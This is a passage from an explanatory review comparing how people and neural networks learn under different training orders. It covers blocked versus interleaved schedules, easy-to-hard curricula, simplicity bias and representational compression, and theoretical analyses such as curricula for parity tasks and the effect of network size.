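The first factor is how strongly cause $k$ predicted the event. The second is how probable the cause was beforehand, which is higher for causes that have been active often or are active now. A small share always goes to a new cause.

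Suppose a learner has read 40 stories set in the Brew House, and the model gives the Brew House cause a prior weight of 50 and a new cause a weight of 1. The model scores each cause by multiplying its weight by the probability of the observed event under that cause. A familiar event has a probability of 0.5 under the Brew House cause, which scores 50 × 0.5 = 25. The new cause gives each of ten possible events a probability of 0.1, so it scores 0.1, and the model stays with the Brew House cause. Then the first Cafe story contains an event with a probability of only 0.001 under the Brew House cause. That cause now scores 0.05 and the new one 0.1, so the model opens a new context and the Brew House knowledge stays intact.

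If the stories alternate from the start, the model doesn't form strong expectations before the first exception. It may put everything into one context, where both outcomes seem about equally likely. No event is then surprising enough for the model to open a second context.

Beukers and colleagues confirmed a prediction of this account. They gave three groups the same mixture of two blocks and 80 alternating stories, with the blocks at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. People who had the blocks first did better than both other groups, and a repeat experiment gave the same result. Since everyone had the same mixture, the order made the difference, as it is supposed to in a curriculum. The groups were small, though, with 12 to 24 people in each after exclusions.

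The model's first version couldn't match people's performance after training in blocks, because one unpredictable step in every story kept switching it back to the old context. A second version, which ignored that step, fitted the average scores but failed to predict which participants would succeed with alternating stories. A third version reproduced the variation among participants by letting simulated learners differ in how readily they open a new context, but nobody has yet measured that readiness in real participants.

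The researchers acknowledge that sorting everything into one context can't fully explain why people fail on alternating stories, since the recurrent network kept everything in one set of weights and succeeded. People must have some further limitation. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a follow-up to the tree experiment, suggests that the brain's signal for the current task fades slowly. When tasks alternate, traces of the last task are still active during the next one and blur the two rules. During a long block, the leftover signal does no harm because it comes from the same task.

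If a learner keeps contexts completely separate, nothing it learns in one can help in another. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs on a series of related mathematical functions. A standard network forgot the earlier functions badly. A set of separate networks, one per function, forgot nothing but had to learn each function from scratch. A single network with a different context signal for each function forgot a little but learned the later functions faster. This last network also reproduced the advantage of training in blocks in the story experiment.

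### Learning in context and learning in weights

The networks in these experiments learned by changing their weights. Large language models can also learn a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) argue in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* that this distinction explains much of the apparent difference between people and machines.

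An earlier study found that people learned categories better from examples grouped in blocks when a simple rule defined the categories, and better from mixed examples when no simple rule did. Researchers later tested whether neural networks show the same pattern. A small network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixing in both cases. The researchers then trained a network on many short tasks with simple rules until it could solve new ones from examples in its input alone. With its weights frozen, this network did better with blocks. When it could learn in both ways at once, it showed the human pattern. If there was a simple rule, it solved the task from the examples in its input, made few errors and therefore changed its weights little. If there wasn't, its errors drove changes to the weights, and mixing worked better.

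The small network did better with blocks because the researchers had trained it on tasks presented in blocks, so this result shows only that a network can be trained to do so. Russin and colleagues gave the nine practice items from the grid task of Dekker and colleagues, as text, to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, two language models that are now old. Both models placed the unpractised items well and did better when the examples came in blocks. Their results are more informative because nobody had trained them specifically to do this. The researchers suspect that the models learned it from ordinary writing, which tends to keep related things together.

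If this account is right, the tree and story experiments compared people who were largely working out rules in their heads with networks that were slowly adjusting their weights. The account also implies that learners trained in blocks remember less later, because little of a task reaches the weights when a learner solves it in context. Studies of human reward learning have found the same trade-off between learning quickly and remembering well. The researchers also predict that people would do better with mixed training on a rotated version of the grid task, in which neither colour nor shape alone determines the row or column, but they did not test this on people.

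### Forgetting in people, and forgetting that depends on similarity

People are also subject to interference. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, asked people to learn where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter position was a fixed angle away from its summer position, say 120° clockwise. After 120 trials, participants moved on to six new plants. For one group the angle stayed the same, for another it changed by 30°, and for a third by 180°. After another 120 trials, the researchers tested everyone on the original plants without telling them whether their winter answers were right. Each group had about 100 people, each matched with a neural network that saw the plants in the same order.

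People and neural networks both started the second task better when its angle was the same as the old one or close to it. Afterwards, however, networks whose angle had changed by 30° applied the new angle to all the old plants, while networks whose angle had changed by 180° went back to the original angle without trouble. People showed the same tendency more weakly, and those in the 30° group were more likely than those in the 180° group to use the wrong angle.

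Gradient descent explains the networks' results. Each plant had its own input to the network, so training on new plants could disrupt what the network had learned about the old ones only through the later weights they shared. When the angles were close, the networks shifted their existing internal pattern, but when the angles were opposite, they built a second pattern and left the first unchanged.

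Within the 30° group, 38 of the 80 people analysed, whom the researchers call lumpers, switched to the new angle for the old plants. The other 42, called splitters, kept the original one. When the second task began, lumpers' accuracy fell by 6 percentage points, against 21 for splitters. Lumpers were also better at inferring the winter position of a plant for which they had never had winter feedback (81% against 69%), but worse at remembering each plant's summer position (60% against 67%). Networks that started with small random weights behaved like lumpers, and those that started with large ones behaved like splitters.

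Holton and colleagues trained everyone on one task after the other, so their experiment can't show whether interleaving the tasks would have worked better. It does show that training in blocks doesn't by itself protect people from interference. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a separate study in which both people and networks showed interference when two tasks were similar but not identical. *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues, 2025) reports that interleaving two tasks hurt people's performance more when the tasks shared an underlying structure.

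If people and networks share some of these weaknesses, the same order of topics might suit both. Singh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Learn*, tested this with 242 online participants, who learned to recognise families of unfamiliar 3D objects that arrived one after another. The researchers also trained several kinds of network on all 60 possible orders and measured how much the best orders for networks differed from the best orders for people. On their measure of disagreement, the gap between networks and people was 0.13 smaller than the gap between random rankings and people.

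The abstract's description of the orders that work for people and for machines as "highly correlated" seems too strong. About four people tried each order, so the human ranking must contain a lot of chance. An automatic method for picking good orders beat chance for networks but barely did so for people. Order also affected the networks' performance far less than replaying stored images did. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the best and worst orders differed by 0.09 on the researchers' effectiveness score. A network that replayed stored images scored 0.99 on average, while one that learned the first digit perfectly and then nothing else would have scored 0.4.

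### Unequal learners

In the tree and story experiments, networks trained on mixed material had nearly perfect scores, which left little room for a better schedule to help. The experiments therefore can't show how much a well-chosen order would help a network learn a harder task. They do show that networks learn poorly when tasks are presented in blocks, a schedule that engineers avoid when they can shuffle the data.

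The participants were also adults with decades of experience, while most of the networks started from random weights. Adults already know that places like gardens and cafés have their own rules. Flesch and colleagues point out that this is why their networks needed many more examples, 10,000 per garden against 200 for people. The recurrent network in the story experiment saw no more stories than people did, but it received a tidy code for each event, whereas people had to read sentences and work out which details mattered. The experiments therefore can't show how much of people's performance comes from the design of the brain and how much from earlier learning. The partial success of the network that had already learned about trees suggests that earlier learning accounts for some of it.

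Most of the tasks also fitted into one sitting, and the object-recognition task took about 20 minutes, whereas someone who learns French and then Spanish has years of sleep, rehearsal and everyday use to help keep them apart. The wedding-film experiment is a partial exception, because blocks still helped on the second day, after everyone had watched more films in a mixed order. Mixing might lead to better results on a test weeks later, as it did in the Florida trial of mathematics worksheets, although those pupils were learning to choose between types of problem rather than between conflicting rules.

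Nearly all the networks were small, and none of the experiments changed the weights of a large pretrained model.

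## Experiments in which people and neural networks learn one task from easy to hard

Three studies from 2026 came closer than the garden and story experiments to testing a curriculum in the strict sense. They trained people and neural networks on the same single task and changed the difficulty of the material during training. Starting with easy material helped both people and networks in all three studies, though in one of them people did just as well when easy and hard material were mixed.

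### Coloured dots and a combined rule

Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, asked 200 people to watch a cloud of moving dots and press one of two keys. The right key depended on colour and direction together, through an exclusive-or (XOR) rule. For one participant, the right key might be F when mostly yellow dots moved up or mostly blue dots moved down, and J when mostly yellow dots moved down or mostly blue dots moved up. Neither colour nor direction helps by itself, since F is the right key for half of the yellow clouds and half of the upward ones.

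The researchers made trials harder by lowering the share of dots that moved together, while the remaining dots moved at random. They assigned 50 people to each of four training orders, all 100 trials long:

- Easy to hard: the share of dots moving together fell steadily from 100% to 40%.
- Random: the same levels of difficulty came in shuffled order.
- Hard: the share stayed at 40% throughout.
- "Bad": early trials showed mostly one half of the combinations, for example the yellow clouds, and later trials showed mostly the other half.

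Everyone then took the same test of 16 hard trials. The networks faced an equivalent problem with noisy points in place of dots. Each network had four hidden units (the units between its input and output), the fewest that can solve the task. The researchers calculated the results for 10,000 sets of random starting weights per training order. The table shows the share of learners who got more than 65% of the test right.

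| Training order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| Random | 40% | 1.1% |
| Hard | 30% | 0% |
| "Bad" | 16% | 0% |

The easy-to-hard group was reliably more accurate than each of the others, including the random group, which had practised on the same range of difficulty. The share of each group that passed 65% is only a rough figure because the test had just 16 trials. A person who guessed on every trial would have about a one-in-ten chance of passing 65%, so the 16% in the "bad" group is not far above what guessing would produce.

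The networks also did best after easy-to-hard training, but far fewer of them passed. The researchers had not tuned them to match people, and a network could also fail to give any answer, which put its chance level below 50%. The order of the groups is therefore more informative than the percentages. That order was the same as for people, except that the networks did clearly better after random than after hard training, while for people the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

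People trained in the "bad" order had the second-highest scores of the four groups at the end of training, and 99.97% of the networks trained this way were above the 65% mark. Hardly any of these people and none of the networks then passed the test. A learner can do well at either stage of this order without combining color and direction, because direction alone gives the right key when nearly all the clouds are yellow and, with the keys swapped, when nearly all are blue.

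This seems to contradict the garden experiment, in which people gained from training in blocks. Strittmatter and colleagues explain that the gardens had two separate rules, whereas the dots have one rule that joins two features. This may not fully explain the difference, because someone could also treat the dot task as two separate rules, one per colour. Another difference is that the mixture of colours changed gradually. If people keep tasks apart by noticing abrupt changes, as in latent-cause models, they would have less to notice when the change is gradual.

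### Which networks catch up

Strittmatter and colleagues then continued training the networks on hard trials only. The networks that had started with easy trials kept their lead when this extra training lasted 100 times as long as the original schedule. When it lasted 1,000 times as long, the networks from the hard and random groups caught up. The networks from the "bad" group never rose above chance.

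Earlier theoretical work on the same kind of network helps to explain the difference. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) describes the four combinations as four clusters of inputs, each of which needs its own hidden unit. If two of the network's four hidden units settle on the same cluster, another cluster has none, and the network generally doesn't recover. In a moderately noisy task, starting with easy examples widens the range of initial weights from which the network ends up covering all four clusters.

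Networks in the hard and random groups were trained on all four clusters from the beginning. Noise slowed their units' learning, but partial solutions were not rewarded, so more training was enough to overcome the delay. In the "bad" group, the units could settle on a solution that worked for half of the clusters and scored well at the time. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that the networks became trapped in this solution, though they do not trace how this happens unit by unit.

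These networks learned faster with an easy start than with a random order, but they did not end up more skilled. Nobody knows whether that is also true of people, whose whole experiment took about five minutes. People in the random-order group might also catch up if they had several hundred more trials.

### A rule with two exceptions

In the bug-sorting task of Rubruck and colleagues, the difficulty comes from exceptions instead of noise. The eight bugs combined two kinds of wings, two body patterns and two kinds of antennae. A single feature, such as the wings, gives the right class for six of them. To classify the other two, a learner also has to look at the other features. For instance, round wings might mean a good bug and double wings a bad one, unless the bug has a striped body and short antennae, in which case the classes swap.

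The researchers paired each of their 207 participants with a network that trained on the same trials in the same order and updated its weights after every trial. The networks had three inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. To identify how each learner sorted the bugs, the researchers compared its answers with nine fixed strategies and with random guessing, allowing for occasional slips. The table shows the shares of learners by strategy at the final test.

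| Share of exceptions during training | People using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule and exceptions | People using rule only | Networks using rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from none to half | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant at a quarter | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Falling from half to none | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Compared with a constant mix, the simple-to-complex order raised the share of people who mastered the task by about 21 percentage points and the share of networks by about 10. With so few networks, the 10-point difference could be due to chance. The networks' average accuracy on the exceptions, a more sensitive measure, was reliably higher, by 7 points.

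*Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* (Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack, 2021) had earlier reported a similar result in people. In a flower-sorting task, people who first saw the exceptions in the second of three training blocks later classified them better than people who saw them from the start, but this advantage came entirely from one of the two exceptions. The other happened to look more like the rest of its category, and people classified it well in either order.

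A simple-to-complex curriculum ends with many exceptions, so learners may do well on exceptions at the test only because they have just seen a lot of them. Rubruck and colleagues checked this by giving every network another 48 trials with the usual quarter of exceptions, so that all three groups finished on the same material. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order shrank from 6.3 points to 4.0 but remained reliable. The harm from the complex-to-simple order disappeared. Networks in that group had done badly on exceptions because they had seen none at the end of training, and the extra 48 trials were enough to correct this.

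Nobody ran this check on people, so recent practice may explain some of their 21-point gain and some of the damage in the group whose exceptions gradually fell to zero.

### Simplicity bias

Rubruck and colleagues attribute learners' difficulty with the two exceptions among the eight bugs to simplicity bias, the tendency to settle on a simple rule that fits most but not all of the data. In the group with a constant mix, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because they were applying the wing rule to bugs that broke it. By the third block, 48% of this group used the rule alone and 25% had added the exceptions. The networks went through the same phase, typically reaching 60% accuracy on the rule-following bugs after 48 trials and on the exceptions only after 144.

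*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) had documented this bias earlier, in networks that relied exclusively on the simplest available feature even when more complex ones predicted the answer equally well. Learners may start with an even simpler strategy. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck and Bauer (2024) found that both networks and people begin by matching how common each answer is, without using the input.

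One way to make "simple" precise is to measure how many bits it takes to write a rule down. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total cost

$$\text{cost} = L + N \times D$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions.

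Suppose the wing rule takes 20 bits to describe and the full rule, with its exceptions, takes 100. The full rule predicts every label, so its $D$ is zero. The wing rule is right three times in four, and correcting it takes about 0.81 bits per bug. Its total is 20 + 0.81$N$, which stays below 100 until the learner has seen about 99 bugs. After that, the full rule has the smaller total. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits that also carried a misleading colour cue and a complicated watermark. As the training set grew, networks moved from one cue to another in the order the formula predicted.

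This accounts for the bias but not for the effect of order. All three groups of bug-sorters saw each bug equally often, and the formula depends only on the number of examples, so it would predict the same result for them all. Explaining the benefit of a curriculum requires looking at what happens inside the network during training.

### Compression and "unlearning"

Rubruck and colleagues propose that learning the simple rule makes the other features harder to use afterwards. A toy network shows how. A feature $x$ reaches the output through two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, so it contributes $a \times b \times x$ to the score. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and vice versa. For the same error, each weight's update is therefore a hundred times smaller when both weights are 0.01 than when both are 1.

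The networks in this study started with weights of about that small size. The wings predict the right answer most often, so their pair of weights grows first, and growth in one weight speeds up growth in the other. The weights for the body and antennae get little of this reinforcement and stay close to zero. The network ends up representing all eight bugs almost entirely by their wings. The researchers call this compression (in a different sense from the bits of the previous calculation) and argue that a good curriculum helps a learner undo it, or "unlearn" the simple rule.

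To measure compression, they recorded how the 32 hidden units responded to each bug and asked how many independent directions these eight responses spread along. Some directions carry much more of the variation than others. The amount along each one is an eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$, and the participation ratio combines them:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

With eigenvalues of 6, 6 and 6, the ratio is 18² / 108 = 3, because the variation is spread evenly over three directions. With 18, 0 and 0, it is 18² / 324 = 1. With 16, 1 and 1, it is 18² / 258, or about 1.26, because one direction dominates although all three are still in use. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer count of dimensions than the number of eigenvalues above zero.

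By the end of training, networks with the simple-to-complex order had an average ratio of 2.37, against 2.27 for a constant mix. The difference was small but reliable, and it arose because the simple-to-complex order moved the two exceptions further apart without changing how well the networks separated the ordinary bugs. Across all 207 networks, those with higher ratios classified the exceptions better, with a correlation of 0.70.

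The curriculum lets the networks learn the simple rule first. The first block contains no exceptions, which deepens the networks' bias toward the rule, and their accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22%. Later blocks contain more and more exceptions until, in the last one, the wing rule is right only half the time. Errors then become frequent enough to drive large changes in the neglected weights, when the network already has the rule to build on. In the complex-to-simple order, learners meet the exceptions before they have a rule, and then have many chances to forget them as exceptions become rarer.

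The researchers couldn't look inside people's heads in the same way, so they used reaction times. Someone who pays attention only to the wings should sort exceptions as quickly as other bugs, while someone who checks the other features should slow down for exceptions. In the third block, when all three groups saw the same share of exceptions, the simple-to-complex group was 15% slower on exceptions and the constant-mix group was 8% slower. The difference just reached statistical significance.

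### What learners bring with them

If a curriculum works by undoing compression, it should help more when learners have compressed more. Rubruck and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,027 new participants, each paired with a neural network. Before the main task, everyone learned to sort a different set of bugs. Half learned to sort them by a single feature, which encourages a learner to ignore the rest, and half by an XOR rule over two features, which requires using both. Everyone then learned the rule with exceptions, either with a constant mix or from simple to complex.

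The early training had the intended effect on the networks, whose participation ratio was 1.09 after learning the one-feature rule and 2.93 after learning the XOR rule. The curriculum then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points in the one-feature group but only 1.8 points in the XOR group.

People followed the same pattern. The table shows how many had mastered both the rule and the exceptions by the last training block.

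| Earlier training | Constant mix | Simple to complex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7% | 78.8% | 37 points |
| XOR rule | 51.4% | 73.4% | 22 points |

The curriculum helped both groups a lot, especially the group with the simpler background. The researchers also estimated how narrowly each person had focused on the one relevant feature by measuring how much they slowed down when that feature changed from one trial to the next. Consistent with the group difference, people with the narrowest focus gained most from the curriculum.

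Rubruck and colleagues also draw on *Category learning in adults but not children benefits from delayed introduction* (Song, Printzlau and colleagues, 2026), which found that adults learned exceptions better when these came late, while children aged 7 to 9 as a group did not. If experience has left adults with more compressed ways of seeing things, they would have more to unlearn. Song and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the brain pathways that store exceptions mature later than those that extract rules. The older children in their sample already showed the adult pattern, which could fit either explanation.

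To test the compression account further, the researchers repeated the second experiment with networks whose hidden layer stayed frozen at its random starting weights, so that training changed only the connections from the hidden units to the output. These networks couldn't compress anything, and their participation ratio was 3.36 whatever they had trained on before. As the account predicts, earlier training no longer affected the benefit of the curriculum, which was 11.1 points after the one-feature rule and 11.3 after XOR.

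But those benefits were more than twice as large as the 5.1 points that ordinary networks gained at best. A curriculum can evidently help a network a great deal without changing its internal representation. The two benefits aren't strictly comparable, because the frozen networks needed much larger starting weights to work. Even so, the control supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Compression explains why a learner's background changes how much it gains from a curriculum, but it doesn't explain all of the gain. Something simpler, such as a concentrated run of exceptions late in training, probably contributes too.

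### When fewer dimensions work better

The third study, *The curriculum effect in visual learning* (Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari, 2026), appears to reach the opposite conclusion about dimensions. Participants learned to say whether a striped patch was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference patch, by 5° in easy trials and 1° in hard ones. They did 1,280 trials over four days. On the fifth day they took a hard test with a new reference angle and new positions on the screen, to see whether their skill carried over. The network was AlexNet, an image classifier already trained to recognise everyday objects, with extra connections from every layer to the output.

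| Training order | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | worst | worst |
| Easy and hard shuffled | as good as easy first | better than hard only |
| Easy first, then hard | as good as shuffled | best |

People thus needed the easy trials but not the easy-to-hard order. Ahissar and Hochstein similarly found that volunteers with mixed displays mastered the easy ones first. In the study by Volk and colleagues, people in the shuffled group levelled off at about 90% on the easy trials halfway through and kept improving on the hard ones, as if they had made a curriculum for themselves. Those who got ahead on the easy trials early did better on the final test, with a correlation of 0.45. The network also learned from easy examples first when the examples were shuffled, but it gained more when the researchers put extra easy ones into its first 25 steps.

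The groups were very small, with six to ten people in each main comparison, so a modest advantage for easy-first training could have gone undetected. The dot experiment had 50 people per group, and a random order was clearly worse. It was also far shorter, and people may need more than 100 trials to progress from easy to hard on their own.

Volk and colleagues examined the 150 units that most influenced the network's decision and estimated how many independent dimensions their activity had. Networks that started with easy trials relied on fewer dimensions, and networks that relied on fewer dimensions did better on the new test. To test whether using fewer dimensions caused the improvement, the researchers identified the influential units in a network that had a largely easy start and restricted a new network to those units. The new network trained only on hard trials and did better than the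 networks with a full curriculum.

In the bug task, by contrast, the better networks had more dimensions. The two results are compatible if the right number depends on the task. Sorting the bugs correctly takes all three features, so a learner can fail by using only one. Judging a tilt takes only one feature, but a learner may also pick up on accidental details, such as texture, that are missing from the test. A good curriculum would then move a learner towards the number of dimensions that the task requires. This explanation is sensible, but nobody has tested it by varying that number within one experiment. Volk and colleagues also found that the link between dimensions and performance held for some network designs but not others.

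### How far the likeness goes

Some of the resemblance between people and networks in the bug experiment was built in. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise and kept the one whose learning curves best matched their participants'. They also assumed that 30% of each network's answers were coin tosses, which limits even a perfect network to 85% accuracy. The noise was also meant to put the networks in conditions where earlier theory suggested a curriculum would help.

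Two checks reduce this concern. The benefit for exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations, so it did not depend on careful tuning. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the settings from the first and refitted only the rate of coin tosses. The larger gain after one-feature training was therefore a prediction about people, and it was correct.

Some differences between people and networks remained after tuning. The curriculum made networks 2.4 points worse on the bugs that followed the rule, whereas people improved on those too. The networks' loss disappeared after the extra balanced block, which suggests that they, unlike people, were forgetting the rule during the final stage, which had many exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues note that if exceptions were rare enough, this loss could cancel the benefit of the curriculum. People also gained more from the curriculum overall.

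The most important limit on applying these results to machine learning is the size of the networks. Those trained on the dots had four hidden units, and those trained on the bugs had 32. When Sarao Mannelli and colleagues enlarged their networks, the benefit of a curriculum shrank and then disappeared, and they saw the same trend on two standard image datasets. Strittmatter and colleagues accept that a brain is not a tiny network and conclude only that it must face some constraint with effects similar to those of small size. AlexNet is far larger and still gained from starting easy, but nearly all of its learning was in the connections to the output, and it was trained on only 1,000 examples. None of the three studies trained a large network on plentiful data, as is normal in machine learning.

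## Mathematical analyses of when training order matters

Theorists can study larger networks and longer training by analysing simplified models, in which they can vary one quantity at a time and calculate the result. However, each result holds only under the assumptions of its model.

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the network's weights and gradient descent moves downhill. If the landscape is a single bowl (a convex loss), every route leads to the same lowest point, so with enough training the order of the examples changes only how quickly the network gets there. If there are several valleys, early examples can determine which one the network ends up in. If the landscape is almost flat, gradient descent has no direction to follow, and a different set of examples may provide one.

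### Parity, a task that gives beginners no signal

In a parity task, every input is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of the inputs. The learner has to find out which ones. With 100 inputs and $k = 3$, there are 161,700 possible sets.

Suppose each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is the product of inputs 4, 17 and 60. Knowing input 4 alone doesn't help predict the label, because the product of the other two is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The same is true of knowing any two of the three, so a learner that has found two of the right inputs does no better than one that has found none. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no help in finding them.

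Biased inputs remove the problem. If every input has an average of $m$, the covariance between a relevant input and the label, which measures how far they vary together, is

$$m^{k-1}(1 - m^2)$$

When $k = 3$ and $m = 0.5$, three inputs in four are +1. Multiplying the label by input 4, one of the three relevant inputs, leaves the product of the other two, which averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The label averages 0.125 and input 4 averages 0.5, so if the two were unrelated, their product would average 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The covariance is the difference, 0.1875. It is zero for an irrelevant input, so the three relevant inputs can be distinguished after about a thousand examples. The table gives the covariance for other cases.

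| Average of each input | Share of inputs equal to +1 | Product of 3 inputs | Product of 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.088 | 0.037 |

Learning a long product requires strongly biased examples, but a network that trains only on these gets little training on balanced ones and makes many errors on them. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) therefore analysed a two-stage curriculum. The network first trains on biased examples, which reveal the relevant inputs, and then on balanced examples, where it learns to combine those inputs.

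They proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn the product of any even number $k$ of inputs this way, with computation that grows as a fixed power of the total number of inputs. Earlier work had shown that when training uses only balanced inputs and gradients have limited precision, the exponent increases with $k$. In their experiment, a network trained with the curriculum learned a product of 20 inputs out of 100 in 16,000 rounds. Its error on balanced inputs stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and then dropped quickly. A network trained without the curriculum was still at chance after 25,000 rounds.

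The proof assumes that the network trains one layer at a time from convenient starting weights, that someone can supply labelled examples with any chosen bias, and that the rule is the same in both stages. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed tasks in which the label is the product of one set of inputs when few inputs are +1, and of a completely different set when more are. They showed that any curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails to make at least one of these tasks learnable.

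Their comparison also has a gap, since the network without a curriculum never received any biased inputs and may have failed because it lacked them, not because of the training order. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, closed this gap by giving both learners the same mixture of a few biased examples and many balanced ones. One learner trained on the biased examples first and then on everything, while the other sampled at random from the mixture throughout.

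They proved that, with $d$ inputs in total, the curriculum needs about $d$ training steps and random sampling needs more, by a factor that grows with $d$. Random sampling is slower because the few biased examples contribute little to each average gradient. The proof covers products of at least six inputs and assumes some noise in the gradients. It also assumes that biased examples are extremely rare, fewer than about one in a million when there are 100 inputs.

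In experiments with less extreme conditions, a network learned a product of five inputs out of 100. It needed more steps as biased examples became rarer, except when it was trained with a curriculum, which kept the number of steps the same. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed most when 1% were biased, but it did harm when half were. With a million examples, the network could learn the task even from balanced inputs alone, so the curriculum saved training time and data but did not raise the level of skill the network could reach with plentiful data.

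### Informative inputs among noisy ones

Saglietti and colleagues analysed a simpler network, with no hidden layer, that sorts examples into two classes. In their main setting, only half of the inputs affect the right answer. In easy examples the irrelevant inputs are all zero, and in hard examples they vary as much as the relevant ones. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so easy examples train only the weights on the relevant inputs.

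When the network used each example once and then discarded it, easy-first training was at least modestly better than a shuffled order for every amount of data in the analysis. It mainly sped up learning and had little effect on the network's final accuracy. The curriculum gave no benefit if all the inputs were relevant. This agrees with Pashler and Mozer's face-sorting experiments, which found a large benefit from easy examples when three-quarters of the features were irrelevant and none when there was no irrelevant variation.

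Engineers usually store the training data and train the network on it many times, and in this model the benefit then disappears. The loss is convex, so after enough training the weights depend only on the data in the last stage. If the last stage contains only hard examples, the network loses what it learned from the easy ones. If it contains all the examples, the network ends with the same weights that uniform sampling would have produced.

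The remedy that Saglietti and colleagues propose is to tie the second stage to the result of the first. The network minimises

$$\text{loss}_2(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - w_1 \rVert^2$$

where $w_1$ is the set of weights it had at the end of the first stage and $\gamma$ is the strength of the tie. Suppose there is a single weight, that the first stage leaves it at 2, and that the loss in the second stage is $(w-1)^2/2$. Without the tie, the weight goes to 1 wherever it started. With $\gamma = 1$, it settles at 1.5, so the first stage has a lasting effect. The method resembles techniques that protect a network from catastrophic interference when it moves to a new task.

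With the tie at its best strength, the curriculum improved final accuracy, provided that a small enough share of the inputs was relevant. When more than half were relevant, dividing the data into stages could reduce accuracy more than the ordering improved it. Hard-first training also beat uniform sampling in much of the range, though it rarely beat easy-first, so some of the improvement came from separating easy and hard examples, whichever came first. The researchers confirmed the benefit on pairs of real photographs placed side by side. The network had to classify the left photograph, and they made examples easier by fading the right one.

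Even in this model, easy to hard is not always the best order. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the order that gives the lowest final error instead of comparing a few orders chosen in advance. With a fixed learning rate, the best order can be easy, then hard, then easy again, but easy to hard becomes best when the learning rate can also change during training. A researcher who tests a curriculum without retuning the learning rate may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about it.

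### Why spare units reduce the benefit

The loss of a network with hidden units can have many local minima, so a curriculum can affect which one the network reaches, even after long training. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues analysed such a case, a task in which each of four clusters of examples needs its own hidden unit.

A simplified calculation shows why large networks are less likely to need a curriculum. Suppose each unit settles on one of the four clusters at random. With four units, the chance that every cluster gets at least one is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. With 10 units it is 78%, and with 20 it is 99%. In the actual model, a unit's initial weights influence where it settles, and a curriculum can make up for bad ones. But if a large network almost always covers all four clusters, a curriculum can improve little. The researchers relate this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large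 networks train well because they are more likely to contain a small part that happens to start with suitable weights.

To separate the effect of order from that of the easy examples, they compared three ways of training a four-unit network for 10,000 steps. In one, the first 1,000 examples were easier, starting with a signal three times the normal strength that gradually weakened. In another, the same easy examples were scattered through training. In the third, there were none. How much the order mattered depended on the noise:

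- With little noise, the curriculum gave faster learning and a lower loss, but the network covered slightly fewer clusters. Some noise early in training can push units out of bad positions, and the easy examples took that noise away.
- With moderate noise, the curriculum gave faster learning, a lower final loss and better coverage.
- With heavy noise, all three networks were close to guessing.

When training lasted much longer and the number of easy examples stayed at 1,000, the concentrated easy examples still helped but the scattered ones no longer did. The remaining gain was in final accuracy, with a negligible advantage in speed. In this model, a small network can gain in both speed and final accuracy, while a sufficiently large one gains almost nothing in the end.

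Results on image data were similar but not identical. On noisy pictures of clothing, the benefit of a curriculum grew as the network's layers widened to 100 units, then shrank as they widened further. Adding layers also reduced the benefit. On altered photographs, the benefit shrank as the researchers added filters, which detect local patterns in an image.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjecture that the result is general, because other work has found that extra units make the loss landscape smoother and closer to a single bowl, where order makes no lasting difference. They acknowledge that curricula do help some very large language and reinforcement learning models, but suggest that even these models may be small relative to the difficulty of their tasks. This is plausible, but it will be hard to test until someone can independently measure how large a network a given task requires.

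### Learning the parts before the whole

Lee and colleagues analysed a reinforcement learning agent whose task combines several component skills. In each episode, the agent makes $T$ two-way choices, and it receives a reward and updates its weights only if all of them are right. It has a small network for each skill and bases each choice on a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. It learns both the skills and how much weight to give each one.

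The curriculum trains each component separately until the agent is expert at it, then moves to the whole task. With $K$ components, the total training time is roughly proportional to

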